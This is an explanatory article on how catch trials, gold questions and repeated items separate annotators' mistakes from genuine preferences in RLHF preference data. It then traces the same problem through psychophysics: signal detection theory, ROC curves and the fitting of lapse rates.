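# Catch trials and control items for separating annotator mistakes from genuine preferences

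## Mistakes, preferences and the items that tell them apart

Companies that build AI chat models pay people, known as annotators, to read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a request from a public dataset about whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the matter to personal taste in 53. Suppose four of five annotators choose the long answer and one chooses the short one. That choice alone doesn't show whether the fifth annotator prefers short answers, stopped reading and clicked at random, or found the two about equally good and might choose the other one tomorrow.

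Researchers who study perception, gambling choices, health and public opinion faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their usual remedy is the control item, which they insert to measure the quality of a person's answers rather than to learn something new.

### What counts as a mistake

A preference is an ordering of the options that a person would stand by after a careful look, and a mistake is an answer they would take back. Economists have been uneasy with the idea of a mistaken choice because they normally infer preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. Under this method, a shopper who picks apples over oranges prefers apples, and the economist Kirby Nielsen said in a Caltech article that it "sounds crazy" to reply that the shopper slipped and really likes oranges.

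In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked laboratory participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the rule. This method lets participants identify their own mistakes, so the researcher doesn't have to decide for them. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgments about how one sentence relates to another, uses a similar test. Annotators explain their labels and later check them, and a label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it.

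Some answers are neither mistakes nor firm preferences. In a close call, the annotator has looked carefully, but the options are so close in value that they could choose either. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, and argue that developers should find out where responses fall on it before combining them.

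### Kinds of control item

Many control items have an answer that the researcher fixed in advance. In crowdsourcing and annotation, these items are called gold questions and look like ordinary work. In perception experiments, they are called catch trials, and they either contain nothing to detect or are so easy that an attentive person would not miss them. In surveys, they are called attention checks and test whether respondents are reading, for example by telling them which box to tick.

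Annotation tasks on AI answers borrow from all of these methods. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements inside AI answers, asked annotators, as a check, which of two versions placed the advertisement earlier. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, deliberately spoiled AI answers by attaching them to the wrong prompts, reversing the word order within sentences or deleting up to a third of the characters. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed to give these answers low ratings. Average accuracy on these items exceeded 97% in the final dataset, partly because those annotators had been removed.

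A dominated option is worse than another on at least one feature and better on none, given how the researcher ranks the values of each feature. A 40% chance of £10 is dominated by a 50% chance of £10. Choosing the 40% chance looks like a mistake, but only if the person ranks those values as the researcher does.

A repeated item is shown to the same person twice and needs no right answer. The reversal rate is the share of repeated items on which the person's two answers differ. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a study of how people want companion robots to behave, used a questionnaire with 40 ordinary scenarios, two instruction checks, one embedded attention check and one repeated scenario. Respondents normally had to pass two of the three checks. The researchers did not exclude anyone for changing their answer to the repeated scenario, which is reasonable because a changed answer is not necessarily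 a failure.

An identical pair, which shows the annotator two copies of the same thing, works as a known-answer item only if the annotator can call them equal. If the annotator must pick one, neither choice is wrong, and the pair can only reveal a habit such as favouring the left side of the screen.

### A formula for one choice

To get from control items to conclusions about ordinary answers, a researcher needs a noise model: a formula for how a preference or perception turns into an answer, including how often and in what way it goes wrong. A simple one for a choice between A and B is

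P(choose A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · logistic(β · (v_A − v_B))

λ is the lapse rate, the probability that a person answers an item at random, however easy it is. Half of these random answers are A, which gives the term λ/2. With probability 1 − λ, the person attends to the item, and the choice depends on the value gap, v_A − v_B, which is how much better A is than B to that person. β sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. At β = 0 the gap has no effect, and at a high β even a small gap determines the choice. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts β(v_A − v_B) into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0, about 0.88 when x is 2 and above 0.99 when x is 5.

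On a very easy item, the gap is so wide that the logistic term is practically 1. The probability of choosing A is then λ/2 + (1 − λ), or 1 − λ/2, so the error rate levels off at λ/2 and widening the gap further will not reduce it. In *Psychophysical measurements in children*, Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017) give the example of a 5% lapse rate, which limits performance to 97.5% correct. Doubling the error rate on very easy items therefore estimates the lapse rate, though fitting it to a full dataset takes more care.

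With λ set to zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, in which the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their value. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add lapses in the same way for annotators of AI answers. A careless annotator flips a coin, and a careful one chooses A with the "true preference probability". They interpret that probability as the preference across a whole population, with each annotator a random draw from it. This is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish weak preferences from disagreement between people. If careful annotators choose A 80% of the time, everyone could lean mildly towards A, or four-fifths of people could firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

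### Three explanations of the same 20%

In the necklace example, A is the long answer, B is the short one, and B receives 20% of the choices. Three pure cases fit that figure exactly.

When 80% of choices favor A, a fifth of annotators may firmly prefer B while the rest firmly prefer A, and nobody makes mistakes. Or everyone may strongly prefer A but lapse 40% of the time and choose at random when they do, so that P(choose A) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Or the item may be a close call for everyone, with no lapses and β times the value gap equal to about 1.39 (ln 4), which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.8.

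If a stable minority prefers B, all annotators give the same answer when they see the pair again, so the reversal rate is zero. If the disagreement comes from lapses or a close call, each answer is an independent draw with an 80% chance of A. An annotator can then reverse by choosing A then B, or B then A, so the expected reversal rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

An easy known-answer item divides annotators differently. Those with a 40% lapse rate get it wrong 20% of the time, while those who never lapse get it right, whatever necklace advice they prefer. Even those who wavered over the close call will rarely miss it. If the value gap on the easy item is five times as wide, their error probability is 1/(1 + 4⁵), or about 0.1%.

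| Explanation | Choices for B | Reversal rate on a repeat | Errors on an easy known-answer item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable minority of 20% | 20% | 0% | about 0% |
| Everyone prefers A, 40% lapse rate | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Close call for everyone | 20% | 32% | about 0% |

Researchers need both repeated items and easy items. Without easy items, they cannot tell whether an annotator who answers a repeated item differently the second time made a mistake or found the options nearly equal. They also need repeats to tell whether an annotator who disagrees with the majority found the options nearly equal or consistently holds a minority preference.

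Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove part of this in general form in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Forced choices without annotators' identities reveal the average lean towards A or B, but in general not how much of the disagreement is persistent. Repeated answers from the same annotators provide that information. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the rate at which different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which annotators reverse their own answers, equals half the variance in people's stable leanings. In the necklace example, different annotators disagree 32% of the time under every explanation. Subtracting the reversal rate leaves 32 percentage points if the explanation is a stable minority, and zero if it is lapses or a close call.

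Their model also covers a case missing from the table, in which the forced choice hides a tie. Suppose three-fifths of annotators prefer A, and the other two-fifths see no difference and toss a coin. B again gets 20%, the reversal rate is 20%, and easy items show no errors. Some mixture of close calls and settled tastes would give the same figures, but a "no preference" option would reveal the ties directly.

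Real data tend to be mixtures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate the similarity of paired AI answers from 1 to 5. The annotators gave identical pairs the expected 5 in 46 of 48 judgments and a 4 in the other two. When they later saw some ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they gave the same rating in only 53 of 72 judgments, though no rating moved by more than a point. They were evidently paying attention but still wavered between neighbouring points on the scale.

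Close calls should also be less stable than clear preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of AI answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 58.6% of cases they had first marked "slightly better" and 73.9% of those marked "much better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with 29 and 46 comparisons it could be chance. More surprisingly, about a quarter of the strong preferences did not hold, which is hard to explain as close calls.

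### What training does with the label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in the simplest version. Annotators rank outputs. Developers then combine the rankings if several people judged the same output, use the result to build a reward model, and adjust the AI model so that its outputs score higher on that reward model. The reward model is trained on human preference labels to predict which output people will prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry model as the standard form of reward model, with scores chosen to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

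Such a model, fitted to the necklace item alone, would score the long answer about 1.39 points higher, whichever explanation is true. That gap is correct if the annotators found the choice close. If the 20% came from lapses, the true gap is much wider, and a model that assumed a lapse rate would learn a wider gap. If the 20% came from a stable minority, the figure doesn't describe any individual annotator, because most strongly prefer the long answer and the rest strongly prefer the other. Saravanan and colleagues match these cases to different responses: averaging out the noise, personalising the model, or asking further questions where forced choices hide ties.

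How much it matters to tell mistakes from preferences depends on how much disagreement is genuine preference. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples across two datasets, and judged that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Factual or other errors in the AI answers played a part in 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Yet standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when people disagreed as when they agreed. By contrast, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noise. The datasets differ, so the findings do not strictly conflict, but if HH-RLHF resembles the other two, a filter that deletes those labels will also delete many genuine preferences.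 When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators instead of individual labels, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Four conditions for calibration

Calibration means using the results on control items to interpret, or correct, the answers to ordinary ones. It needs four conditions.

**The researcher knows the control answer.** Liu and colleagues note that preference data typically have no "true label", since annotators may legitimately differ. The necklace pair therefore can't serve as a gold question, but a scrambled answer can. Coyne adds that the annotators' role matters. Designers may grade annotators who stand in for them against the designers' own labels and treat dissent as error, but when annotators represent the public, disagreement is part of what the designers asked for. The item must also be easy enough. When β times the gap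 is 3, an annotator who never lapses still errs 4.7% of the time, so doubling the error rate to estimate the lapse rate would give 9.5% instead of zero.

Using control items to estimate errors on ordinary items assumes that the error rate is the same on both. An annotator can reject scrambled text at a glance but has to read to compare a 356-word text with a 53-word one, and may give up sooner on the reading. Witton and colleagues warn that catch trials are informative only if lapses do not depend on difficulty or on position in the session. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) studied people who each faced 90 choices between gambles, and found that "trembles", the economists' word for lapses, became rarer with experience. If the same is true of annotators, control items bunched at the start would overstate the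 error rate for the rest of the session. Pay may also matter, since higher incentives lower the lapse rate in the theoretical model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026).

The 32% in the table assumes that errors are independent, so that a second answer is a fresh draw. If annotators remember and copy their first answer on half of the repeats, the reversal rate for a close call falls to 16%, and half of the wavering looks like settled disagreement. Lapses may also cluster in certain people. If two-fifths of annotators click at random throughout and the others never do, easy items still show 20% errors, but the reversal rate is 20% instead of 32%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an annotator's state during the work bias many labels together. And someone who misreads the instructions will make the same mistake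 twice, which on a repeat looks exactly like a preference.

Estimating a lapse rate from control items assumes that the items do not alter behaviour. A change in people's answers caused by the presence of control items is called reactivity. Witton and colleagues note that an easy catch trial among hard ones may stand out and get a more careful response than the trials around it. The researcher then underestimates the lapse rate on the other trials. If the checks instead make people more careful throughout, the estimate may be right for that study, but it will not apply to data that other annotators produced without checks.

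## Blank trials in detection experiments

Blank trials, in which there is nothing to detect, are among the oldest control items. Nineteenth-century psychologists measured the sense of touch by pressing two points against the skin to find the smallest gap at which a person could feel both. Sometimes they pressed only one point, and people still reported two. German researchers called this a *Vexirfehler*, roughly a "trick error". Tawney, in *Ueber die Wahrnehmung zweier Punkte mittelst des Tastsinnes*, described it as often noticed but hardly explained, which suggests that experimenters were already using such trials. He had meant to study how training affects touch, but the errors interfered with this.

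Experimenters of the time mostly took observers' reports as direct descriptions of what they felt, so they treated a "yes" on a blank trial as the observer's fault. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, writes that these false stimuli were meant to catch observers who had misunderstood the instructions or were lying. He calls the practice "primarily defensive", a way of selecting data worth analysing. Appalachian State University's course notes, *Theory of Signal Detectability*, link catch trials to a belief that training could rid observers of bias.

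But an honest person can also say "yes" too readily, and without blank trials nobody would find out. In Galanter's example, an experimenter plays a faint tone on every trial, as in some hearing tests, and a listener who knows this can report the tone every time without hearing it. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives a similar example from memory research, in which people study 25 faces and later see only those 25 again. Someone who remembers none of them but says "yes" to each gets a perfect score.

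With blank trials, the experimenter can measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of signal trials on which the person says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which they do. These terms apparently date from the Second World War, when, as *Statistical Decision Theory* recounts, someone had to decide whether a possible enemy submarine justified a depth charge. If a listener has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the estimate of how well they hear depends on how we explain the false alarms, and psychologists have proposed two main explanations.

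### False alarms as guesses

Under high-threshold theory, a person detects a signal if it crosses a sensory threshold and otherwise gets no information from it. The threshold is "high" in the sense that a blank trial never crosses it, so every "yes" on a blank is a guess.

Let p be the probability that the person truly detects a signal, and g the probability that they guess "yes" when they have detected nothing. The false-alarm rate F and the hit rate H are then

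F = g

H = p + (1 − p) · g

Putting F in place of g gives H − F = p(1 − F), and so

p = (H − F)/(1 − F) = (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75

Out of 100 signals, the listener detects 75 and guesses "yes" on 5 of the other 25, for a total of 80 hits. The correction assumes that the listener guesses at the same rate on undetected signals as on blank trials, because in high-threshold theory a signal that doesn't cross the threshold is indistinguishable from a blank to the listener.

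### False alarms as noisy evidence

Signal detection theory drops that all-or-nothing threshold. Each trial gives the person some amount of evidence, which varies at random even when the stimulus stays the same. Signals produce more evidence than blanks on average, but the two ranges overlap. The person chooses a criterion and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A false alarm occurs when the evidence on a blank trial exceeds the criterion.

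The OECS traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 explained why the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. Random noise in the nervous system changes the sensation, so a person can report truthfully what they felt and still be wrong. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied this idea to people looking for light signals against a uniformly lit background, and Green and Swets's 1966 textbook became a standard account.

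In the simplest version, evidence on blank trials and evidence on signal trials both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. For the listener, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The criterion lies midway between the two averages, because misses and false alarms are equally common. If the listener adopts a stricter criterion, hits and false alarms both fall, but d′ stays at 1.68.

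On this account, the 75% figure does not correspond to anything in the listener's head, because there is no fixed set of trials on which they "really" heard the tone and there are no guesses to subtract.

### The curve test

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to distinguish the theories, because each theory has two adjustable quantities and can fit the pair exactly. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter keeps the signal the same and changes how willing the person is to say "yes".

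Experimenters can use money to change how readily people say "yes". In one payoff scheme Galanter describes, a hit earns a dollar and a false alarm costs very little, which should produce many more "yes" answers. In another, a hit earns ten cents and a false alarm costs a dollar. Experimenters can also change the share of blank trials, since people who expect few signals tend to be more cautious. Each condition gives one point on a graph of hits against false alarms, and the points together trace a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

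For the listener, high-threshold theory predicts a straight line from 75% hits with no false alarms to 100% of both. Signal detection theory predicts a curve that starts at no hits and no false alarms, climbs steeply and then flattens.

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, describes another possible model, with two thresholds. The person is sometimes certain that the signal is there, sometimes certain that it is absent, and otherwise guesses. For 80% hits and 20% false alarms, the model gives a person who is certain on 60% of trials and guesses on the other 40%, saying "yes" on half of those guesses. A 40% lapse rate would produce the same figures in someone who otherwise never made a mistake. The model also predicts a straight line, but a steeper one.

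All three models fit the listener's original results. They diverge when the same listener becomes stricter or more lenient:

| False alarms | Hits, high threshold | Hits, two thresholds | Hits, signal detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 65% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 85% | 100% | 92% |

The strict condition is more useful here. If the listener really detects 75% of the tones, severe fines for false alarms should barely lower the hit rate. If the evidence is continuous, the listener should lose more than a third of the hits.

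The data did not fit the straight ROCs that threshold models predict. Galanter reproduces results from a 1967 study with Holman, in which changing the payoffs and the frequency of signals moved hits and false alarms together while the signal stayed the same. Swets collected ROCs from experiments on the senses and memory, and from weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and lie detection, and found that they were curved. They become roughly straight only when both axes are converted to z units. Signal detection theory implies this pattern, but threshold models do not.

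The simplest version of signal detection theory also failed, though less badly. If signals and blanks produced equally variable evidence, the converted lines would all have a slope of 1. Swets reports slopes mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, with some as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5. Experiments that Swets, Tanner and Birdsall published in 1961 had already produced lopsided curves, which would arise if evidence varied more on signal trials than on blanks. The theory can allow for this by letting the two spreads differ, but then one pair of rates is not enough to measure sensitivity.

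### What remains of the threshold

Threshold models are still used in some areas. *The psychophysics of visual search* describes high-threshold theory as "largely discredited" for simple detection and discrimination, but still used in research on how people search a display for a target. Memory researchers still argue about whether some recollections are all-or-nothing, and the shape of the ROC is central to that dispute. The OECS treats confidence judgments as evidence against a purely binary signal. People can say they are 100%, 90% or 80% sure they have seen a face before, which is easy to explain if memory strength is continuous.

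Memory researchers often use the simpler correction H − F, which belongs to the two-threshold model, and this also has a practical defence. Swets cites a 1984 article by Gillund and Shiffrin whose conclusions were the same with d′ measures. He thinks such agreement is likely when people make misses and false alarms about equally often. With a lopsided criterion, such as one that holds false alarms to 5%, the measures diverge considerably.

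A more recent objection is to signal detection theory itself. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, point out that testing the same people with different methods gives conflicting results about their senses, which the theory cannot explain. Their alternative, the indecision model, separates what a person senses from how they judge it and how they report the judgment. It allows for people who cannot tell and have to guess because the experimenter offers only two answers. Fechner had recorded such undecided judgments, but then counted each as half right and half wrong. A good noise model may therefore need to include guessing, even though the high-threshold account of guessing is wrong.

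### One set of blanks, several corrections

The choice of model can change who appears to perform better. The OECS compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. Person A has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, while person B says "old" much more readily and has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The three common ways of scoring them disagree:

| Measure | Person A | Person B |
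|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 84% | 74% |
| High-threshold correction | 81% | 96% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A has the better memory by percentage correct, B is well ahead after the correction for guessing, and the two are equal by d′. Using uncorrected percentage correct doesn't avoid this problem, because that measure also fits only certain models. Swets concludes that there is "no model-free approach" to such data.

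The error can be large. On the steepest ROC he considers, the score after the high-threshold correction rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 as the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, although the person's accuracy has not changed. An experimenter could easily mistake this shift in caution for an improvement in hearing. d′ also changes with the criterion when the signal and noise distributions have unequal spreads. On one asymmetric ROC, it falls from about 2.7 to 1.3 as the criterion loosens.

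Blank trials can therefore calibrate a noise model only if the model has the right form, and adding more of them will not reveal that the form is wrong. A thousand blanks would estimate the listener's false-alarm rate very precisely but would not help choose between 75%, 60% and a d′ of 1.68. Data collected at several decision criteria would help. Swets recommends at least four points on the ROC curve where possible, or confidence ratings, which supply several points from one set of trials. The area under the curve then measures accuracy independently of the criterion the person used.

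The false-alarm rate is also a poor measure of inattention. A listener who concentrates on every trial will still produce false alarms if the tone is faint and their criterion is lenient, so experimenters use very easy trials to estimate lapses.

### Blank trials return to threshold measurement

Many experimenters still leave out blank trials when they set the difficulty of a task. They first find each participant's threshold, the stimulus strength that gives a chosen level of performance. A common method is the staircase, in which the target appears on every trial and the experimenter makes it fainter after two hits in a row and stronger after a miss. Someone who says "yes" freely will look more sensitive than they are, and a cautious person will look less sensitive than they are.

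*A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* (Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues, 2026) restores blank trials to the staircase procedure. Participants looked for grey circles in a briefly flashed checkerboard. In the new staircase, each block of ten trials had five with circles and five without. The contrast for the next block depended on the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers, with a target of 70% accuracy. The researchers then tested 69 people at the contrast each method had produced, with blanks on half the trials.

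Accuracy was 71% at the contrast from the new staircase and 84% at the one from the classic staircase. The blanks helped when they guided the choice of contrast during the session, but adding them was not enough by itself. When the researchers added blanks to an older method that uses a fixed set of contrasts, accuracy in the later test was again 84%. A separate control experiment with 25 people kept the ten-trial blocks but removed the blanks, and accuracy was about 80%.

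Part of this advantage comes from the choice of target. The classic staircase targets about 70% hits, while the new one targets 70% accuracy. With the 8% false alarms that participants made at the classic staircase's contrast, 70% hits would have meant 81% accuracy. The different target therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 points by which the classic method overshot 70% accuracy. The classic method also overshot its own target, with 77% hits, and its results were less dependable, with 49% of participants scoring 90% or more in the test, compared with 7% under the new method.

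"Bias-free" is also too strong. When half the trials are blank, accuracy is the measure that goes with Swets's two-threshold model, and it still mixes sensitivity with caution. Tarasi and colleagues list several combinations that give 70% accuracy, including 70% hits with 30% false alarms (d′ = 1.05) and 45% hits with 5% false alarms (d′ = 1.52). A cautious participant can therefore reach the same target as a neutral one with a d′ almost 50% higher. Their participants were in fact cautious, averaging 52% hits and 11% false alarms at the new threshold. A staircase that adjusted contrast to hold d′ constant would address this more directly, though five blanks per block are far too few to estimate d′ well.

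## Easy trials and the lapse rate

To estimate lapses, experimenters use catch trials with a very strong signal instead of blank ones. Even one miss on such a trial can change what they conclude from the harder trials, because they usually fit a single curve to all the trials.

### The psychometric function

That curve is the psychometric function, which plots performance against stimulus strength. Suppose a person sees two brief displays and has to say which one contained a faint pattern. When the pattern is too faint to see, they are right half the time by luck. As its contrast increases, their accuracy climbs along an S-shaped curve and levels off near 100%. With two options, the formula is

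P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the stimulus strength, λ is the lapse rate, and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the signal becomes easier to perceive. The guess rate is the floor of the curve, here 50%. The threshold is the strength at which F(x) reaches a chosen value, often 0.5, which means 75% correct for someone who never lapses. The slope is the steepness of F at the threshold. When it is high, a small increase in contrast takes the person from mostly guessing to seeing the pattern clearly. The lapse rate sets the ceiling of the curve at 1 − λ/2.

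Wichmann and Hill's (2001) influential article on fitting such curves uses λ for the error rate at the ceiling. This rate is half the lapse rate if people guess whenever they lapse, but it also includes lapses that don't end in a guess, such as missed deadlines counted as wrong answers.

### One miss in 300 trials

Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes 50 trials at each of six contrasts. With one trial left, the observer has made no errors at the highest contrast, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks, misses the pattern and guesses wrong, so accuracy at that contrast drops from 100% to 98%. Experimenters commonly assumed that nobody lapses and fixed the curve's ceiling at 100%. With that assumption, the slope falls to 0.560, and an experimenter would conclude that the observer's vision improves much more gradually with contrast than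 it does.

The slope changes so much because experimenters fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which selects the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Under the original curve, the chance of an error at the highest contrast was about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), so a single error there practically rules that curve out. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, only a flatter curve can make the error more probable. The flatter curve raises the chance of an error there to about 1 in 500, but it fits the middle of the data badly. When Wichmann and Hill let the ceiling vary, it dropped to 98.6% and the slope returned to 1.062.

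To see how often this would matter, they ran 672,000 simulated experiments. The simulated observers had ceiling errors of 0% to 5% and completed between 120 and 960 trials, with the six stimulus strengths arranged in seven different ways. Assuming no lapses made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow and shifted thresholds by up to 8% of the range of strengths. The distortion was greatest when some trials were easy. Leaving out easy trials is a poor solution because they also carry a lot of information about the slope.

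Running more trials made the problem worse, because the margin of error shrank while the bias stayed the same. Experimenters would become more confident in a wrong answer. With 960 trials, the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval.

To reduce the bias, Wichmann and Hill estimated the ceiling error together with the threshold and slope, but kept it between 0% and 6%. They reasoned that an observer with a higher rate needs "extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement". In their simulations, this almost eliminated the bias with 480 or more trials, though 120 trials were sometimes too few. Fixing the ceiling error at a small value such as 2% worked only if the true figure was within about one percentage point of it. Wichmann's own fits ranged from 0% to 5% even for a single observer, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming one fixed error rate for everyone, as some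 RLHF work does.

The remedy corrects the slope, but Wichmann and Hill say that the fitted ceiling error is a poor estimate of the true one, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials have a visible effect. An observer with a 2% ceiling error has a 20% chance of making no errors in 80 very easy trials. This didn't trouble Wichmann and Hill, who were studying perception, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure how often people lapse.

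### When the data contain no easy trials

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and found the same bias when he assumed that nobody lapses. However, he could not reproduce the success of Wichmann and Hill's recommended remedy, as thresholds and slopes were still biased when he let the ceiling error vary. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, adds that the bias was especially large with adaptive methods such as staircases, which tend to concentrate trials near the threshold and leave few near the ceiling.

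*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to the curve-fitting software Palamedes Toolbox, which Prins helped develop, shows why this matters. In its example, a simulated observer who never lapses completes 600 trials at each of five strengths. The observer is right only 85% of the time even at the highest strength. The best-fitting curve has a ceiling error of 6.6%, although the true figure is zero. It also puts the threshold at −0.29 instead of 0 on the scale used, and makes the slope 27% too steep.

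Yet the fitted curve and the true one differ by less than a percentage point at all five strengths. They separate clearly only at higher strengths, where the true curve approaches 100% and the fitted one levels off at 93.4%. The simulated experiment has no trials there, so the data can't show which curve is right. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates is barely narrower than the range assumed at the start.

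The guide recommends adding very easy "free trials", which are catch trials used to calibrate a noise model rather than to exclude people. These take time away from harder trials, so Prins developed an adaptive method that includes an easy trial only when it is the best way to learn more about the threshold or slope. Another option is to estimate one lapse rate from several conditions together, which provides more data but assumes that people lapse equally often in every condition.

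### Lapse rates in children and adults

Lapse rates differ widely between groups. Witton and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Talcott and others in which 350 children aged 7 to 12 judged the pitch of tones and got 19% of easy catch trials wrong, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Witton and colleagues compare this with "lapse rates" of about 5% in trained adults, a figure they take from Wichmann and Hill. Both numbers are error rates. If participants had two options and guessed at random when they lapsed, the lapse rates would be about 38% and 10%.

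Doubling the children's error rate to estimate their lapse rate assumes that every error was a lapse. Witton and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes test children in classrooms or corridors, where distraction can cause lapses, but also that children may struggle to apply an idea such as pitch consistently. A child who is unsure what "higher" means for a sound may answer wrongly while paying full attention.

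Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, used easy trials to check how much inattention affects thresholds. They showed 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults two sets of moving dots and asked which set moved faster. Each participant did the task with three methods of choosing the speeds: a fixed set of speeds, a staircase, and QUEST, which updates an estimate of the threshold after every answer. With each method, the researchers included 16 catch trials in which one set moved more than five times as fast as the other.

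The younger children made more errors on these trials than the older children, who made more than the adults. Just over half of all participants made no errors. The error rate did not differ detectably between the three methods.

Sixteen trials give only a rough estimate of one person's lapse rate. A single error implies a lapse rate of 12.5%, and two errors imply 25%. Someone with a true lapse rate of 10% would have a 44% chance of getting every catch trial right. Catch-trial errors correlated with the lapse rates from the fitted curves (coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70), but the researchers had included the catch trials when fitting those curves, so the two measures were not independent.

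Manning and colleagues then used simulations to test whether lapses could explain why children seem worse at judging speed. When they fitted a full curve to the data, a 25% lapse rate raised the threshold by 0.18 to 0.26 degrees per second, depending on the method. The youngest children's thresholds were 0.8 degrees per second above the adults', so lapses probably explain only part of the difference. The choice of analysis mattered more at high lapse rates. For an observer with a true threshold of 0.97 degrees per second and a 40% lapse rate, QUEST's own estimate of the threshold was 2.57 degrees per second higher than the estimate from a curve fitted to the same answers.

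The catch-trial errors seem to reflect more than lapses. After adjusting for age, participants who made at least one error had thresholds 0.40 degrees per second higher than those who made none, a larger difference than a 25% lapse rate would produce in the simulations. Manning and colleagues suggest that errors could also come from great difficulty with the task, forgetting how to respond, or low motivation. Excluding everyone who fails a catch trial could therefore remove people whose perception really is worse and make the group look more sensitive than it is.

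### Lapses that depend on reward

The psychometric function treats lapses as random slips unrelated to the stimulus. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, tested this in rats. The rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, and judged whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. They earned a drop of water by going right for fast rates and left for slow ones.

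In 17 rats, the average lapse rate was 6% when clicks and flashes came together, 17% for flashes alone and 21% for clicks alone. Clumsy movements can't explain this difference, since they should be equally common in every condition. Inattention might explain it if clicks and flashes together hold a rat's attention better. To test this, the researchers included some combined trials where the clicks varied as before but the flashes stayed at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that they gave almost no information. These trials should have been just as noticeable as the other combined trials, but the rats lapsed more on them.

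Pisupati and colleagues argue that the rats were exploring. A rat that isn't certain which side is rewarded for which stimulus may occasionally try the other side to find out. It has more reason to do this when the stimuli are hard to judge, because it then can't be sure which stimulus a reward was for.

To test this idea, the researchers changed the size of the reward drop on the right. When it was 1.5 times larger, the rats lapsed less on fast stimuli, which called for going right, but just as often on slow ones. When it was 1.5 times smaller, they lapsed more on fast stimuli and again just as often on slow ones. A rat that wasn't attending wouldn't know whether the stimulus was fast or slow, so a change in its guessing should have affected both. Each of these tests used only three rats, but a test with five gave a similar result. Lapses on fast stimuli increased when the researchers rewarded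 half of the wrong choices on those stimuli.

The experiment also included "sure bet" trials, in which a light showed the rat where to find water. The rats chose the wrong side on only about 1% of these trials, whatever the size of the rewards. An experimenter who used them as catch trials would have concluded that the rats hardly ever lapsed, although they lapsed far more often in the main task. Most of those lapses apparently came from having to judge a rate and remember what it meant, which the sure bets did not require.

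The differences between conditions also affected the fitted curves. When the researchers assumed one lapse rate for all conditions, or capped it at 10%, the rats appeared to combine sight and sound better than the theoretical optimum. Their performance matched the optimum when the researchers fitted a separate lapse rate for each condition. Pooling conditions to get a better estimate, as the Palamedes guide suggests, would have caused the same error.

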